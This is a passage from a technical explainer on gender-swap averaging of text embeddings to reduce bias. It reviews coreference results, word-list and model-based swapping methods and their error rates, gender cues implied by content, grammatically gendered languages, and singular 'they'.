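$$g_i = \big[x^*_{\text{start}},\; x^*_{\text{end}},\; \hat{x}_i,\; \phi(i)\big]$$

The first two parts describe the first and last words in context, and $\phi(i)$ encodes the length. The part $\hat{x}_i$ is a weighted sum of the input vectors of the words in the expression, meant to pick out the main word. For a one-word expression such as "she", the only weight is 1, so $\hat{x}_i$ is the input vector of "she". In the 2018 version, the LSTMs that compute the first two parts take ELMo embeddings as input, while $\hat{x}_i$ uses a separate set of GloVe vectors. Averaging ELMo therefore does not change this third part.

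To decide whether two expressions refer to the same person, the system uses their vectors and the coordinate-by-coordinate product of those vectors. Suppose one coordinate of the GloVe vectors encodes gender, with invented values of +1 for "she", −1 for "he", +0.5 for "secretary" and −0.5 for "physician". The product is +0.5 for "she" with "secretary" and "he" with "physician", and −0.5 for the other two pairs. A system that has learned to link expressions with a positive product will follow the stereotype, whatever ELMo contributes.

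Setting the coordinate to zero for both occupations makes all four products zero, even though "he" and "she" still differ. This is why debiasing the GloVe vectors of occupations could help so much. It may not remove the whole gap, because the network can still combine the pronoun's gender, from its GloVe vector or its letters, with the occupation's gender in the averaged ELMo vector.

The system could easily have learned such a habit from its training data. Zhao and colleagues found in 2018 that over 80% of the entities referred to by a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes are male, and that male mentions are more than twice as likely to contain a job title. Augmentation targets the habit itself by making gender and occupation uncorrelated in the training data. Neutralization leaves the habit in place and is meant to remove the gender information it depends on, which fails if the system can get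 that information another way.

### Evidence that GloVe matters most

A later experiment supports this explanation. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) tests the same 2018 system with unaltered ELMo vectors and several debiased versions of GloVe. With ordinary GloVe, the gap was 29.0 points, close to the 29.6 of 2019. Removing a gender direction from the GloVe vectors reduced it to 7.4. GN-GloVe, which confines gender to one coordinate so that a developer can drop it, reduced it to 2.3. Two other debiased versions left gaps of 10.0 and 19.6 points.

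So most of the gap can disappear without any change to ELMo. Dawkins concludes that passing this test doesn't require debiasing the contextual embeddings. The result also fits the interpretation that the first 2019 variant changed only GloVe.

But Dawkins retrained the system for every version of GloVe, so this isn't a direct measurement of the bias left over in 2019. A system that never sees gendered occupation vectors in GloVe may never learn to rely on them, whereas the 2019 system had already learned to use ordinary GloVe when the team changed its inputs. Even with retraining, swap augmentation wasn't sufficient. Dawkins still found a gap of 8.0 points with ordinary GloVe and swapped training copies, and removing the gender direction from GloVe as well reduced it to 2.1.

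Inexact swaps are a less likely cause. Errors should be most common in sentences with "her", for which the 2018 swapping program chose a counterpart by part of speech. The template for sentences with a grammatical cue uses an object pronoun ("told her about a new patient"), while the meaning-only template typically has a subject pronoun ("because she was overwhelmed"). If bad swaps were the main problem, neutralization should do worst on sentences with a grammatical cue, but the gap there was only 1.1 points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the grammatical cue could be hiding some of the damage.

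Averaging the GloVe and character inputs too, without retraining, could settle the matter. If the swaps are exact, the gap would have to be zero. However, the loss on OntoNotes would probably be larger than 1.6 points, because the system could no longer use "she" to choose between a man and a woman mentioned earlier. The inputs that were not averaged in the 2019 experiment may therefore have preserved the system's accuracy as well as its bias.

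### How far the result carries

The experiment tested one encoder on one task in one language. WinoBias uses short template sentences that are deliberately hard, and the gap in ordinary text is likely to be much smaller. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the gendered words in the OntoNotes development set in 2018, the F1 of the older neural system fell only from 66.4 to 65.9.

WinoBias also tests only stereotypes triggered by a gendered pronoun. Dawkins's new test set includes sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", where "they" refers to the nurse. The same system was 17.4 percentage points less accurate when the roles were reversed so that "they" referred to the doctor. Swap averaging could not have changed this, because the sentences contain no explicitly gendered word to swap.

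Swap averaging appears not to have been tested in later published work on the embeddings of BERT or a newer model. Repeating the WinoBias comparison on such a model would be informative only if the system also had inputs other than the averaged embeddings, as it did in 2019. Without other inputs, the accuracy gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences would be zero by construction, and the open questions would be how much accuracy the system loses and which stereotypes the original and swapped sentences share.

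## Can a program find the words that must be swapped?

A program can find most gendered words, but no method so far finds all of them. Word lists miss some and swap other words that have nothing to do with gender. Language models can use context to avoid these mistakes, but they sometimes change other parts of the text. Measured error rates range from 0.2% of sentences, in a novel whose characters were renamed by hand, to about 60% in one check of a plain word list.

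### Word lists

The simplest program looks up each word in a list of pairs and replaces it with its partner. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) picked their pairs by hand in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) counted 124 pairs in that list and then added names.

Most of the pairs are obvious, such as "king" and "queen", but the list also pairs "governor" with "matron". It includes "gentleman" and "lady" but lacks "gentlemen", and it pairs "ladies" only with "lords", so "ladies and gentlemen" would become "lords and gentlemen".

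Other pairs treat a neutral word as male. Because "manager" is paired with "manageress", "The manager said she was late" would become "The manageress said he was late". The copy contradicts itself, and the averaged vector for "manager" would include a female job title that was not in the original.

Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, built a much longer list to swap the genders in two whole novels, *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*. The list has over 930 entries because every plural and possessive has its own entry. An earlier version added those endings by rule and produced words such as "mans".

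The right list also depends on its purpose. Draelos wanted to move the novels to a world ruled by women, so the list changes "petticoat" to "trousers". In swap averaging, that entry would blur what a person was wearing. Draelos's list also changes "gown" to "coat" but leaves "coat" unchanged. Swap averaging can't use such one-way entries because its swaps have to be reversible.

### Choosing between "him" and "his"

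Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", Lu and colleagues used part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role. With correct tags, "her teacher was proud of her" becomes "his teacher was proud of him".

Lu and colleagues used the tags already in their dataset. A new text has no such tags, so another program has to add them and may get some wrong. "His" causes a similar problem in the other direction, because it can become "her" or "hers".

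### Words with two senses and words not on the list

Even a long word list with good handling of grammar can fail when a word has two senses. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran Hall Maudslay and colleagues' method on short biographies. In one woman's biography, it changed "received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy".

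This swap is reversible, since "spinster" turns back into "bachelor", but it still undermines the fairness guarantee. Consider a woman and a man with the same degree:

- The woman's average combines "her Bachelor" with "his Spinster".
- The man's average combines "his Bachelor" with "her Spinster".

In a contextual model, these two averages will generally differ. The proof shows only that a text and its own swapped copy have the same average. It applies to the man and the woman only if swapping her text produces the text he would really have had.

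Words missing from the list cause a different error. Another biography said "Laura discovered her passion for programming after teaching herself some Python". The swapped copy began with "Anthony discovered his passion" but still had "teaching herself", because the list contained neither "himself" nor "herself". A missed word is the same in both sentences, so averaging them doesn't remove its gender information, and "herself" still reveals Laura's gender.

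Adding the missing pair is easy once someone notices it. Some words with two meanings are easy to handle too. Draelos's program swaps "Count" only when it has a capital letter, so that "I count the apples" does not become "I countess the apples". Draelos says the program cannot wrongly change a neutral word, because it can only change words on the list. However, the list pairs "buck" with "doe", so "buck" meaning a dollar would presumably become "doe".

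### Names

If a program swaps pronouns but not names, "Anna told Mark that she had won" becomes "Anna told Mark that he had won", and the winner now seems to be Mark instead of Anna. The method then averages embeddings of two sentences that differ in who won, not only in gender.

Lu and colleagues avoided this by leaving a gendered word unchanged if it refers to the same person as a proper noun. Their example was "Queen Elizabeth", which would otherwise become "King Elizabeth". Under this rule, the sentence about Anna and Mark stays as it is. This preserves the facts, but the averaged embedding is then the same as the ordinary one and keeps all its bias.

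The rule also requires knowing whom each word refers to. Lu and colleagues took this information from the coreference labels in their training data. At test time, those labels are unavailable because the coreference system has to produce them. A second system could supply them, but it might also rely on stereotypes.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues argued that the rule can even strengthen bias when developers use the copies for training. In their example, a text about Tom says "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the rule copies the sentence unchanged, so "he" now appears with "executive" twice in the training data. Swap averaging adds nothing to the training data, so it avoids this problem. But under the rule, it would have no effect on texts whose gendered words all refer to people named in them, which probably include most CVs and reference letters.

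Some evidence supports the argument. When Lu and colleagues trained a language model on swapped copies, occupational bias fell by 85% with the plain list and by 46% with the grammar rules. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained static embeddings on news text and measured how strongly the vectors linked men with maths and women with art. The effect size was 1.32 without any swapping, 1.16 with Lu and colleagues' grammar rules and 0.67 with the plain list. When they swapped names too, they found no significant link in the stereotypical direction. Swapping names helped less on Wikipedia, where the effect size fell from 1.64 to 1.06.

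Their method gives each first name a fixed partner of the other gender. They used US Social Security records, which count how many boys and girls received each name, and took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender. Each name is a point with two coordinates: how many people of its more common gender have it, and how many of the other gender. The program then looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total distance,

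$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i} \lVert v_i - w_{\pi(i)} \rVert,$$

where $v_i$ is the point for the $i$-th male name and $w_{\pi(i)}$ is the point for its female partner. A standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, solves this exactly. A name that 50,000 boys and 500 girls had received would ideally get a partner that 50,000 girls and 500 boys had received.

Names must be matched on both frequency and gender-specificity. Matching on frequency alone might pair "Taylor", which is common for both genders, with "John", and a man called Taylor would become John. If names were matched only on gender-specificity, a very common name such as "James" might be paired with a rare one such as "Sybil". In a training corpus, "Sybil" would then appear mostly in contexts taken from men's texts and would become a new sign of maleness.

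The pairing is one-to-one, so it is also reversible, as swap averaging requires. But some names, such as "Rose", "Mark" and "Amber", are also ordinary words, so Hall Maudslay and colleagues used a program that recognises names in context. Fixed pairs can also make one person look like two. In one biography, the same woman was called both "Christina" and "Kristina", which became "Joe" and then "Gilbert" in the swapped copy.

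*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) used fiction passages with two men and two women. The researchers swapped the gendered words and exchanged the men's names with the women's, which kept the relations between the characters intact. In the same way, "Anna told Mark that she had won" would become "Mark told Anna that he had won", where the speaker is still the winner. Human annotators then identified whom the pronoun referred to in every version, and the researchers discarded a passage if the pronoun no longer referred to the character in the same role.

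They also swapped names between people of the same gender to measure how much a name matters apart from gender. A coreference system using SpanBERT-large was right about one version and wrong about the other in 6.0% of these pairs, compared with 7.5% when the gender changed too. Most of the effect of a name swap therefore had little to do with gender. Averaging the vectors of two names also blurs whatever else the model associates with each name.

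Tests of current models often swap names as well. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests language models on emergency-room cases, changes the patient's gender and first name together, taking the new name from a pool that matches the patient's race. A second version keeps the name, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The test leaves out 22 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, because they have no plausible swap. Text can also reveal gender without using any gendered words.

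### A rewriter trained on corrected swaps

Tokpo and Calders tried to fix the list's errors by training a model to rewrite whole texts. The obstacle was a lack of training data, since few texts exist in both a male and a female version. They made their own in four steps:

1. Produce a first copy of each text with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' word and name lists.
2. Use ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words, to find and blank out words that don't fit the context, such as "Spinster" before "of Accountancy".
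3. Have BART, a model that can fill gaps in text, choose new words for the blanks.
4. Discard copies that a gender classifier still assigns to the original gender.

They then trained another copy of BART to turn each original into its corrected copy. The training loss had two parts:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \log P(\bar{g} \mid \text{output})$$

The first part rewards the model for predicting each word $y_t$ of the corrected copy from the original $x$ and the words before it. The second rewards it when a separate classifier assigns the output to the opposite gender $\bar{g}$. When Tokpo and Calders skipped the first three corrections and trained the model directly on the word list's output, its gender-transfer score on biographies fell from 99.0% to 66.4%.

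The gender-transfer score measures how much the copies have changed gender, as judged by a classifier. The rewriter scored 99.0% on biographies and 76.3% on online comments, but the word list with names did almost as well, at 98.7% and 75.7%. The low scores on comments may be due more to the classifier than to either method. Unaltered comments should score near zero but scored 21.3%, so even a perfect swap might reach only about 79%.

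Fluency improved more clearly, at least on comments. Tokpo and Calders measured it by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. On biographies, perplexity was 59.7 for the rewriter and 59.8 for the word list. On comments, it was 92.8 for the rewriter and 109.5 for the word list, compared with 100.8 for the original comments. They note that the comments contained many mistakes. Since the rewritten comments were more fluent than the originals, the rewriter probably also made changes unrelated to gender.

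Their sample outputs confirm this. The rewriter correctly produced "himself" and "herself" and replaced a name that the word list had missed. But it also changed a Bachelor of Nursing into a Master of Nursing, and "I couldn't read an article" into "I didn't even read an article". Such changes may do little harm in training data, but swap averaging would mix the two degrees or the two claims, and rewriting the copy is not guaranteed to restore the original.

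*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) also automated the word list. Starting from only "she" and "he", its program looks for other words whose contextual embeddings seem gendered, then generates a counterpart for each. The new rewriter's text was more fluent than the word list's, but its gender-transfer score on comments was 70.7%, compared with 79.0% for the list. The automatic list would also need repair before use in swap averaging, because it maps "Peter", "Robert" and "Maximilian" all to "Mary", and a program could not determine which name to restore.

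### Large language models

A chatbot can write a swapped copy without special training. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders tried this on a biography of a woman who won "Miss Ukraine-Earth" and "Miss Earth". ChatGPT changed only "Miss", writing "Mr. Ukraine-Earth" and "Mr. Earth", but Llama 3 8B also changed the contests, writing "Mister Ukraine-Hero" and "Mister Hero". ChatGPT tended to leave some names unchanged, especially those of public figures, which can preserve the facts but leaves gender in the text.

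In July 2026, Draelos gave ChatGPT the start of *The Great Gatsby* and asked it to swap only the gendered words. In a sentence about a male dog and a "Finnish woman" who made the narrator's bed and cooked breakfast, ChatGPT changed the dog's gender but not the woman's. Draelos attributes the error to the stereotype that women cook. One example can't establish the cause, and Draelos did not measure how often such errors occur. If the explanation is right, chatbots would be most likely to miss swaps in the sentences where the stereotype is strongest.

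More detailed instructions may help. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses a prompt that names the characters whose gender should change and asks for the fewest possible edits. If the narrator's gender changes, the partner's changes too, but everyone else's stays the same. A word list can't be this selective and would turn "She drove her son to school" into "He drove his daughter to school", whereas a rewriter that changes only the parent would write "He drove his son to school". The second version is closer to counterfactual fairness, which concerns a change to one person. But the rewriter has to identify whom each word refers to, and a prompt cannot guarantee that a second swap restores the original.

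*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) starts from word lists and gives a language model only limited subtasks, so that the model has less chance to add its own bias. When people checked 100 swapped sentences, they found the plain word swap right in only 40% of the gender cases, and the version that took account of grammar and context right in over 70%. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) gives the model a larger role. It has Llama 3 8B rephrase each swapped sentence and add context, so the result is no longer a minimal swap.

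Draelos's program restricts the language model most. It replaces each "her" with "him/his" and has the model choose the correct one. It does the same for "his", with "her/hers" as the options. Ordinary code then inserts the answer and checks that it was one of the two options, so the model can't change any other word. The model can still choose the wrong option, as when "Daisy put her arm through his" became "David put his arm through her".

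### Rules that can be reversed

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does the swap without a language model. The method has to swap every response a chatbot produces during training so that it can compare or average the rewards of the two versions. A second model would take a lot of compute and might introduce gender changes of its own.

Their program replaces all the listed words in a single pass. It changes "her" to "him" if a verb like "gave" comes right before it or a word like "tomorrow" comes right after it, and to "his" in all other cases. For example, it correctly changes "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" to "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it".

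Demir and colleagues designed the rules so that a second swap restores the original. The neighbouring words are normally the same in both versions, so the program should make the same choice in each direction. They acknowledge that the program can still fail on rare constructions. Taken literally, the rule would turn "I gave his manager the report" into "I gave her manager the report" and then into "I gave him manager the report", unless a more specific rule prevented this.

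The program also leaves some passages unchanged, including quotations, computer code, web and email addresses, and fixed phrases in which a listed word doesn't describe a person. The examples given for these phrases, like "White House", come from the race version of the swap, but the program could protect "Bachelor of Science" in the same way.

Leaving quotations unswapped keeps the record of what someone said accurate, but it can also leave gendered words in both versions of a sentence. If a reference letter says "Her manager wrote, 'She is reliable,'" the swapped copy says "His manager wrote, 'She is reliable.'" Averaging does not remove the quoted "she", and the copy now seems to be about two people.

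The program also doesn't change names, so it would make the mistake with Anna and Mark. And it swaps the gendered words for everyone in the text, not just the person the prompt is about. These limits matter less here than they would for embedding a CV, because many chatbot responses name nobody. Demir and colleagues do not report how often the program makes mistakes.

### How often swaps go wrong

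Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, checked 500 random sentences from their swapped web text and found errors in 22. Most of the errors were mismatched pronouns. For example, one sentence kept the name of the male baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia but said that "she only allowed 1 hit".

| Method | Sentences in sample or book | Faulty |
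|---|---|---|
| Word list, Gupta and colleagues | 500 | 4.4% |
| Word list, Görge and colleagues | 100 | about 60% |
| List with grammar and context, Görge and colleagues | 100 | under 30% |
| Long list and hand-paired names, *The Great Gatsby* | 3,407 | 1.2% |
| Long list and hand-paired names, *Pride and Prejudice* | 7,104 | 0.2% |

The difference between 4.4% and 60% is too large to come from the word lists alone. The two teams probably also used different kinds of sentences and different standards of correctness. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what text was used and which errors the reviewers looked for.

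Draelos's low error rates depended on a person identifying the characters, over 50 in one novel and over 80 in the other, and choosing a new name for each. Draelos read all of the swapped *Gatsby* but only long excerpts of *Pride and Prejudice*, so the second book may contain more errors than were found. The *Gatsby* rate in the table is slightly higher than the 1% that Draelos gives, because Draelos divides the 42 faulty sentences by the number of gendered words instead of the number of sentences. Some of the 42 were matters of taste. For example, Draelos moved a spot of shaving lather from a man's cheekbone to a woman's ankle.

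### Why errors matter more at test time

Gupta and colleagues considered an error rate of 4.4% acceptable because they used the copies as training data. A model learns from patterns across many sentences, so a few odd ones have little effect if their errors are unrelated. Systematic errors are more harmful. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders found that a rewriter trained on a word list's faulty copies made the same mistakes as the list.

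Swap averaging uses only one copy of each text, and that copy makes up half of the result. If $s(x)$ is the correct copy and $\hat{s}(x)$ is the faulty one, the error in the averaged embedding is

$$\hat{m}(x) - m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\hat{s}(x)) - f(s(x))\big].$$

No other examples cancel this error. The larger it is, the more a predictor's outputs for the two versions can differ. Running the program again doesn't help, because its fixed rules make the same mistake every time.

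Longer texts are also more likely to contain an error. If each sentence has probability $p$ of a faulty swap and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ sentences is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a reference letter of 20 sentences, an error rate of 4.4% gives a 59% chance of at least one faulty swap, and a rate of 1.2% gives 21%. A single leftover "herself" can reveal the applicant's gender, even if the faulty sentence barely moves the vector of the whole letter.

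A developer can catch some of these errors by swapping the copy back and comparing it with the original. This would expose a confusion of "his" and "him". It would miss a word list that omits "herself", or a "Bachelor of Accountancy" changed to a "Spinster of Accountancy", because in both cases swapping back restores the original text.

In practice the errors are not independent, because a name missing from the program's list causes an error wherever it appears. Hall Maudslay and colleagues' pairs come from the most common names in US records, so the program is probably more likely to make faulty copies of sentences about people with rare or foreign names. A hiring tool that used such a list could treat Anna and Mark alike and still treat Onelki Garcia unfairly every time he applied.

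## What happens when gender is implied by content, grammar or a non-binary identity?

Even a perfect word swap leaves some gender information in the averaged embedding, because texts also reveal gender through facts about people's lives. In languages such as Spanish, the program has to change articles and adjectives as well. When a text calls someone "they", swapping "he" and "she" changes nothing, so that person doesn't get an averaged embedding.

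### Gender in the content

An invented biography reads, "Dr. Hall studied chemistry at Wellesley College. She finished her thesis while pregnant with her second child." In the swapped copy, the second sentence becomes "He finished his thesis while pregnant with his second child." The program swapped the pronouns correctly, but both versions still imply that Dr. Hall is a woman, because Wellesley is a women's college and nearly everyone who has been pregnant is a woman. In the earlier notation, this information is in the shared part $c(x)$, which averaging keeps.

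A longer word list would not help much. If the biography said "a women's college", the program could write "a men's college", but pregnancy has no male counterpart.

Because the average depends only on the two versions together, it can't reveal more about gender than a reader could infer from both without knowing which was the original. Experiments that delete or neutralise the gendered words in a text, then try to predict gender from the rest, are therefore a good guide to what averaging leaves behind.

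In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. They deleted first names, pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", then tested whether classifiers could still predict each person's gender. The test used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so guessing would be right half the time and knowing the occupation would not help. A classifier that only recorded which words occurred was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%.

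A longer word list would remove part of this signal. The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", none of which the researchers had deleted. But some of these words describe a person's work. Swapping would turn "She specialises in women's health" into "He specialises in men's health", and the average would blend two medical fields. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that too many words correlated with gender to delete them all.

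The leftover signal matters when a program uses biographies to make decisions. With the gendered words left in, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons as surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones, so women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test but 11.6% of those it recognised. Deleting the gendered words narrowed such gaps and barely affected overall accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

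De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a swap test. When they removed first names and swapped the other gendered words, the predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. If the classifier's only input were averaged embeddings and the swap were reversible, no predictions would change. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that swapping the words in a biography is not the same as changing the person's gender.

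### Evidence from letters, CVs and online profiles

Longer word lists weaken the gender signal but don't remove it. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US medical training programme. They replaced names with placeholders and changed every male word on a long list to its female counterpart, so that all the letters appeared to be about women.

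A classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model, was almost perfect on letters that still had their pronouns. On the altered letters, it recognised 74% of the men and 40% of the women. Its macro F1, which gives both genders equal weight, was 0.577, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Its overall accuracy was 63%, lower than the 69% it would have achieved by always answering "man", because 69% of the letters were about men.

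The remaining clues included "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" in women's letters, and "military", "combat" and "humble" in men's. Some of these probably reflect facts about the applicants, while others may reflect how the writers see men and women. Averaging would keep both kinds. When Alexander and colleagues also masked the most telling words, the DistilBERT score fell only to 0.55. The score for a larger model, Llama 2, fell from 0.561 to 0.408, but 0.408 is exactly the score for always answering "man". Llama 2 was probably giving the same answer every time, so its lower score doesn't show that the clues were gone.

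Texts written by language models also contain such clues. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German CVs generated by several models after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. Even for Qwen 8B, where the signal was weaker, a classifier predicted gender with 67% accuracy. The clues were a few ordinary words, such as "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" ("results-oriented").

Details that imply gender can affect a language model's decisions. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral, anonymised CVs from a Singapore setting. They added details such as languages, hobbies and volunteer work to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. Language models inferred gender from the hobbies and activities, and they favoured CVs with details that suggested Chinese or white men.

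It is also hard to find all these clues in the embedding itself. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings of users' answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with embeddings of the users' self-descriptions. They looked for directions along which the two vary together. On the mathematics site, the strength of the link declined only gradually from one direction to the next, so information about users was spread over many directions. That information covers everything a profile can reveal, including location and profession, so the result is only indirect evidence about gender.

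Shao and colleagues then removed 50 of these directions and trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was helpful. The gender gap in the share of helpful answers that the classifier recognised fell from 2.8 to 1.4 points on the mathematics site and from 11.6 to 10.4 on Super User, a site about computers, but rose from 0.3 to 1.5 on Stack Overflow. These modest results are also uncertain because the researchers inferred each user's gender from a display name.

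Swap averaging moves each embedding along a single line, towards the embedding of the swapped copy. If the clues to gender in a text's content are spread over many other directions, averaging will not remove most of them.

### Swaps that produce an implausible text

A sentence about a pregnant "he" is also an unusual input, since an encoder's training data contains few like it. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency-room triage, Young and Matthews avoided this problem by leaving such cases out. They first excluded 4,577 obstetric visits from the hospital records, and later left the 22 other cases unswapped.

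A hospital can't leave patients out, so it would need a rule for these texts. One option is to skip the swap and use the ordinary embedding. This would usually reveal little that the content didn't already reveal, but it could harm a pregnant trans man. Unlike their averages, the ordinary embeddings of "he is pregnant" and "she is pregnant" differ, so a program could treat him differently from a pregnant woman. Another option is to change the medical condition too, but turning a prostate complaint into an ovarian one produces a plausible text about a different illness.

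Young and Matthews also tested which part of a swap affects a language model's answer. The models assigned each patient one of five levels of urgency. For two of the models, they compared a full swap with changing only the gender word and pronouns, and with changing only the name. The name-only test kept the name's gender the same, replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", for example, so it measures sensitivity to names in general.

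In the table, the ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did. It does not apply to the name-only test because that test doesn't compare women with men.

| What changed | Gemini 3 Flash: different level | Gemini 3 Flash: ratio | DeepSeek-V3.1: different level | DeepSeek-V3.1: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
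| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only | 18.5% | – | 9.9% | – |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the gender word put women at a disadvantage. The full swap had the strongest effect for chest pain, where the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Yet changing the name to another of the same gender changed the level almost as often as changing the gender did. Many of the changes probably reflect sensitivity to small differences in wording, so the ratio of women to men given the less urgent level is better evidence of gender bias than the share of answers that changed.

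For Gemini 3 Flash, changing one element altered more answers than changing both. This may be because Young and Matthews ran the separate tests through a different online service from the main test, so the Gemini figures are weak evidence of how names and gender words interact. A mismatch such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male" is a less likely cause, because the name-only test had no mismatch and gave nearly the same rate.

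### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled") becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta" if the engineer is a woman. Four of the six words change. A program that replaced only the noun would write "El ingeniera alemán", which is ungrammatical. In Hebrew, verbs also mark gender.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a four-step method for such languages:

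1. Analyse the sentence to find each word's base form, part of speech, gender and number, and its grammatical links to other words.
2. Change the gender of a noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other words have to change.
4. Write those words in their new forms.

The third step uses a probability model. Let $g_i$ stand for the grammatical features of word $i$, such as gender and number. For a sentence of $n$ words, the probability of a full set of features is

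$$P(g_1, \dots, g_n) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i} k_i(g_i) \prod_{i \sim j} a_{ij}(g_i, g_j)$$

where the second product covers every pair of grammatically linked words, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor $a_{ij}$ depends on the two words' parts of speech and the type of link between them. It is large when the words agree in the way the grammar requires, as an adjective and its noun do. The factor $k_i$ equals a constant $\alpha > 1$ if word $i$ keeps its original features and 1 if it doesn't, so the model prefers to change as little as possible. In "El ingeniero compró una mesa" ("The engineer bought a table"), "mesa" should stay feminine because it doesn't have to agree with the engineer.

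Zmigrod and colleagues tested the method on 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences. It produced the right form for 90% of the Spanish words and 87% of the Hebrew words, excluding the noun they had changed themselves. These figures seem to include words that didn't need to change. Of the words that did, the method identified about 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, and averaging does not remove the gender of the ones it missed.

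The method has particular trouble with lists of nouns. In "Él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("He is an engineer and a writer"), it may change "ingeniero" to "ingeniera" but leave "escritor" masculine. Two nouns joined by "and" can have different genders, and the model has no information about whether they describe the same person. Plurals are also difficult because "los ingenieros" can be a group of men or a mixed group, but "las ingenieras" are all women, so the swap changes more than the gender of one person.

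The team trained language models on the copies, which reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average across four languages. They also trained a Spanish model on crude copies in which only the noun had changed, and it gave the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" a slightly higher probability than the correct "El ingeniero bueno" ("The good engineer"). If swap averaging used a crude copy, that copy would supply half of the embedding.

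Nouns for objects create a different problem, because people can associate their grammatical gender with ideas about men and women. Spanish writers often give the moon ("la luna") feminine traits and the sun ("el sol") masculine ones. A correct swap doesn't change these nouns, so any gender information in their vectors remains in the average.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate this grammatical gender from the gender of people. They placed almost 6,000 nouns for objects in each of Spanish and French into neutral template sentences. The method that worked best was also the simplest: subtract the mean vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine nouns to get a direction $d_g$, then remove that direction from every embedding $e$:

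$$d_g = \bar{e}_{\text{masc}} - \bar{e}_{\text{fem}}, \qquad e' = e - \frac{e \cdot d_g}{\|d_g\|^2}\, d_g$$

Removing $d_g$ reduced the gender gap between masculine and feminine object nouns by 96% to 99%, depending on the model. It left 76% to 92% of the gap between male and female job titles, such as "profesor" and "profesora". The two signals overlap but are largely separable in these languages. A developer could in principle remove $d_g$ to reduce the gap for objects and use swap averaging to reduce it for people. Xiao and Li measured only gaps within the embeddings, so their results don't show whether this would make systems that use them fairer.

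### Singular "they" and averages over more than two versions

A program that swaps only "he" and "she" leaves "The nurse said they were tired" unchanged. That sentence keeps its original embedding, while the "he" and "she" versions share an averaged one. A predictor that gives male and female nurses the same result can therefore still give a different result for a nurse who uses "they".

The natural extension is to average three versions:

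$$m_3(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[f(x_{\text{he}}) + f(x_{\text{she}}) + f(x_{\text{they}})\big]$$

All three texts then have the same embedding, if the program produces the same three texts whichever one it starts with. The weights can be unequal, as long as they are fixed, sum to one, and are each tied to a particular pronoun. Giving extra weight to the original text would reveal which version was the original.

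Writing the "they" version of a sentence takes more than replacing a word. In *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) aimed to produce training sentences in which "they" clearly refers to one person. Their program uses a coreference system to check that the pronoun refers to a single person, then corrects the verb, changing "she is" to "they are". It leaves words such as "actress" unchanged, because someone who uses "they" may also use a gendered noun.

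Changing "they" back to "he" or "she" is harder because "they" can also be plural. In "The nurse told the patients that they could leave", replacing "they" with "she" changes who can leave. Changing a pronoun to "they" can also lose information. If "Anna told Mark that she had won" becomes "Anna told Mark that they had won", the winner could be Anna, Mark or both. The program can't reliably restore the original, so the condition for a shared average isn't met.

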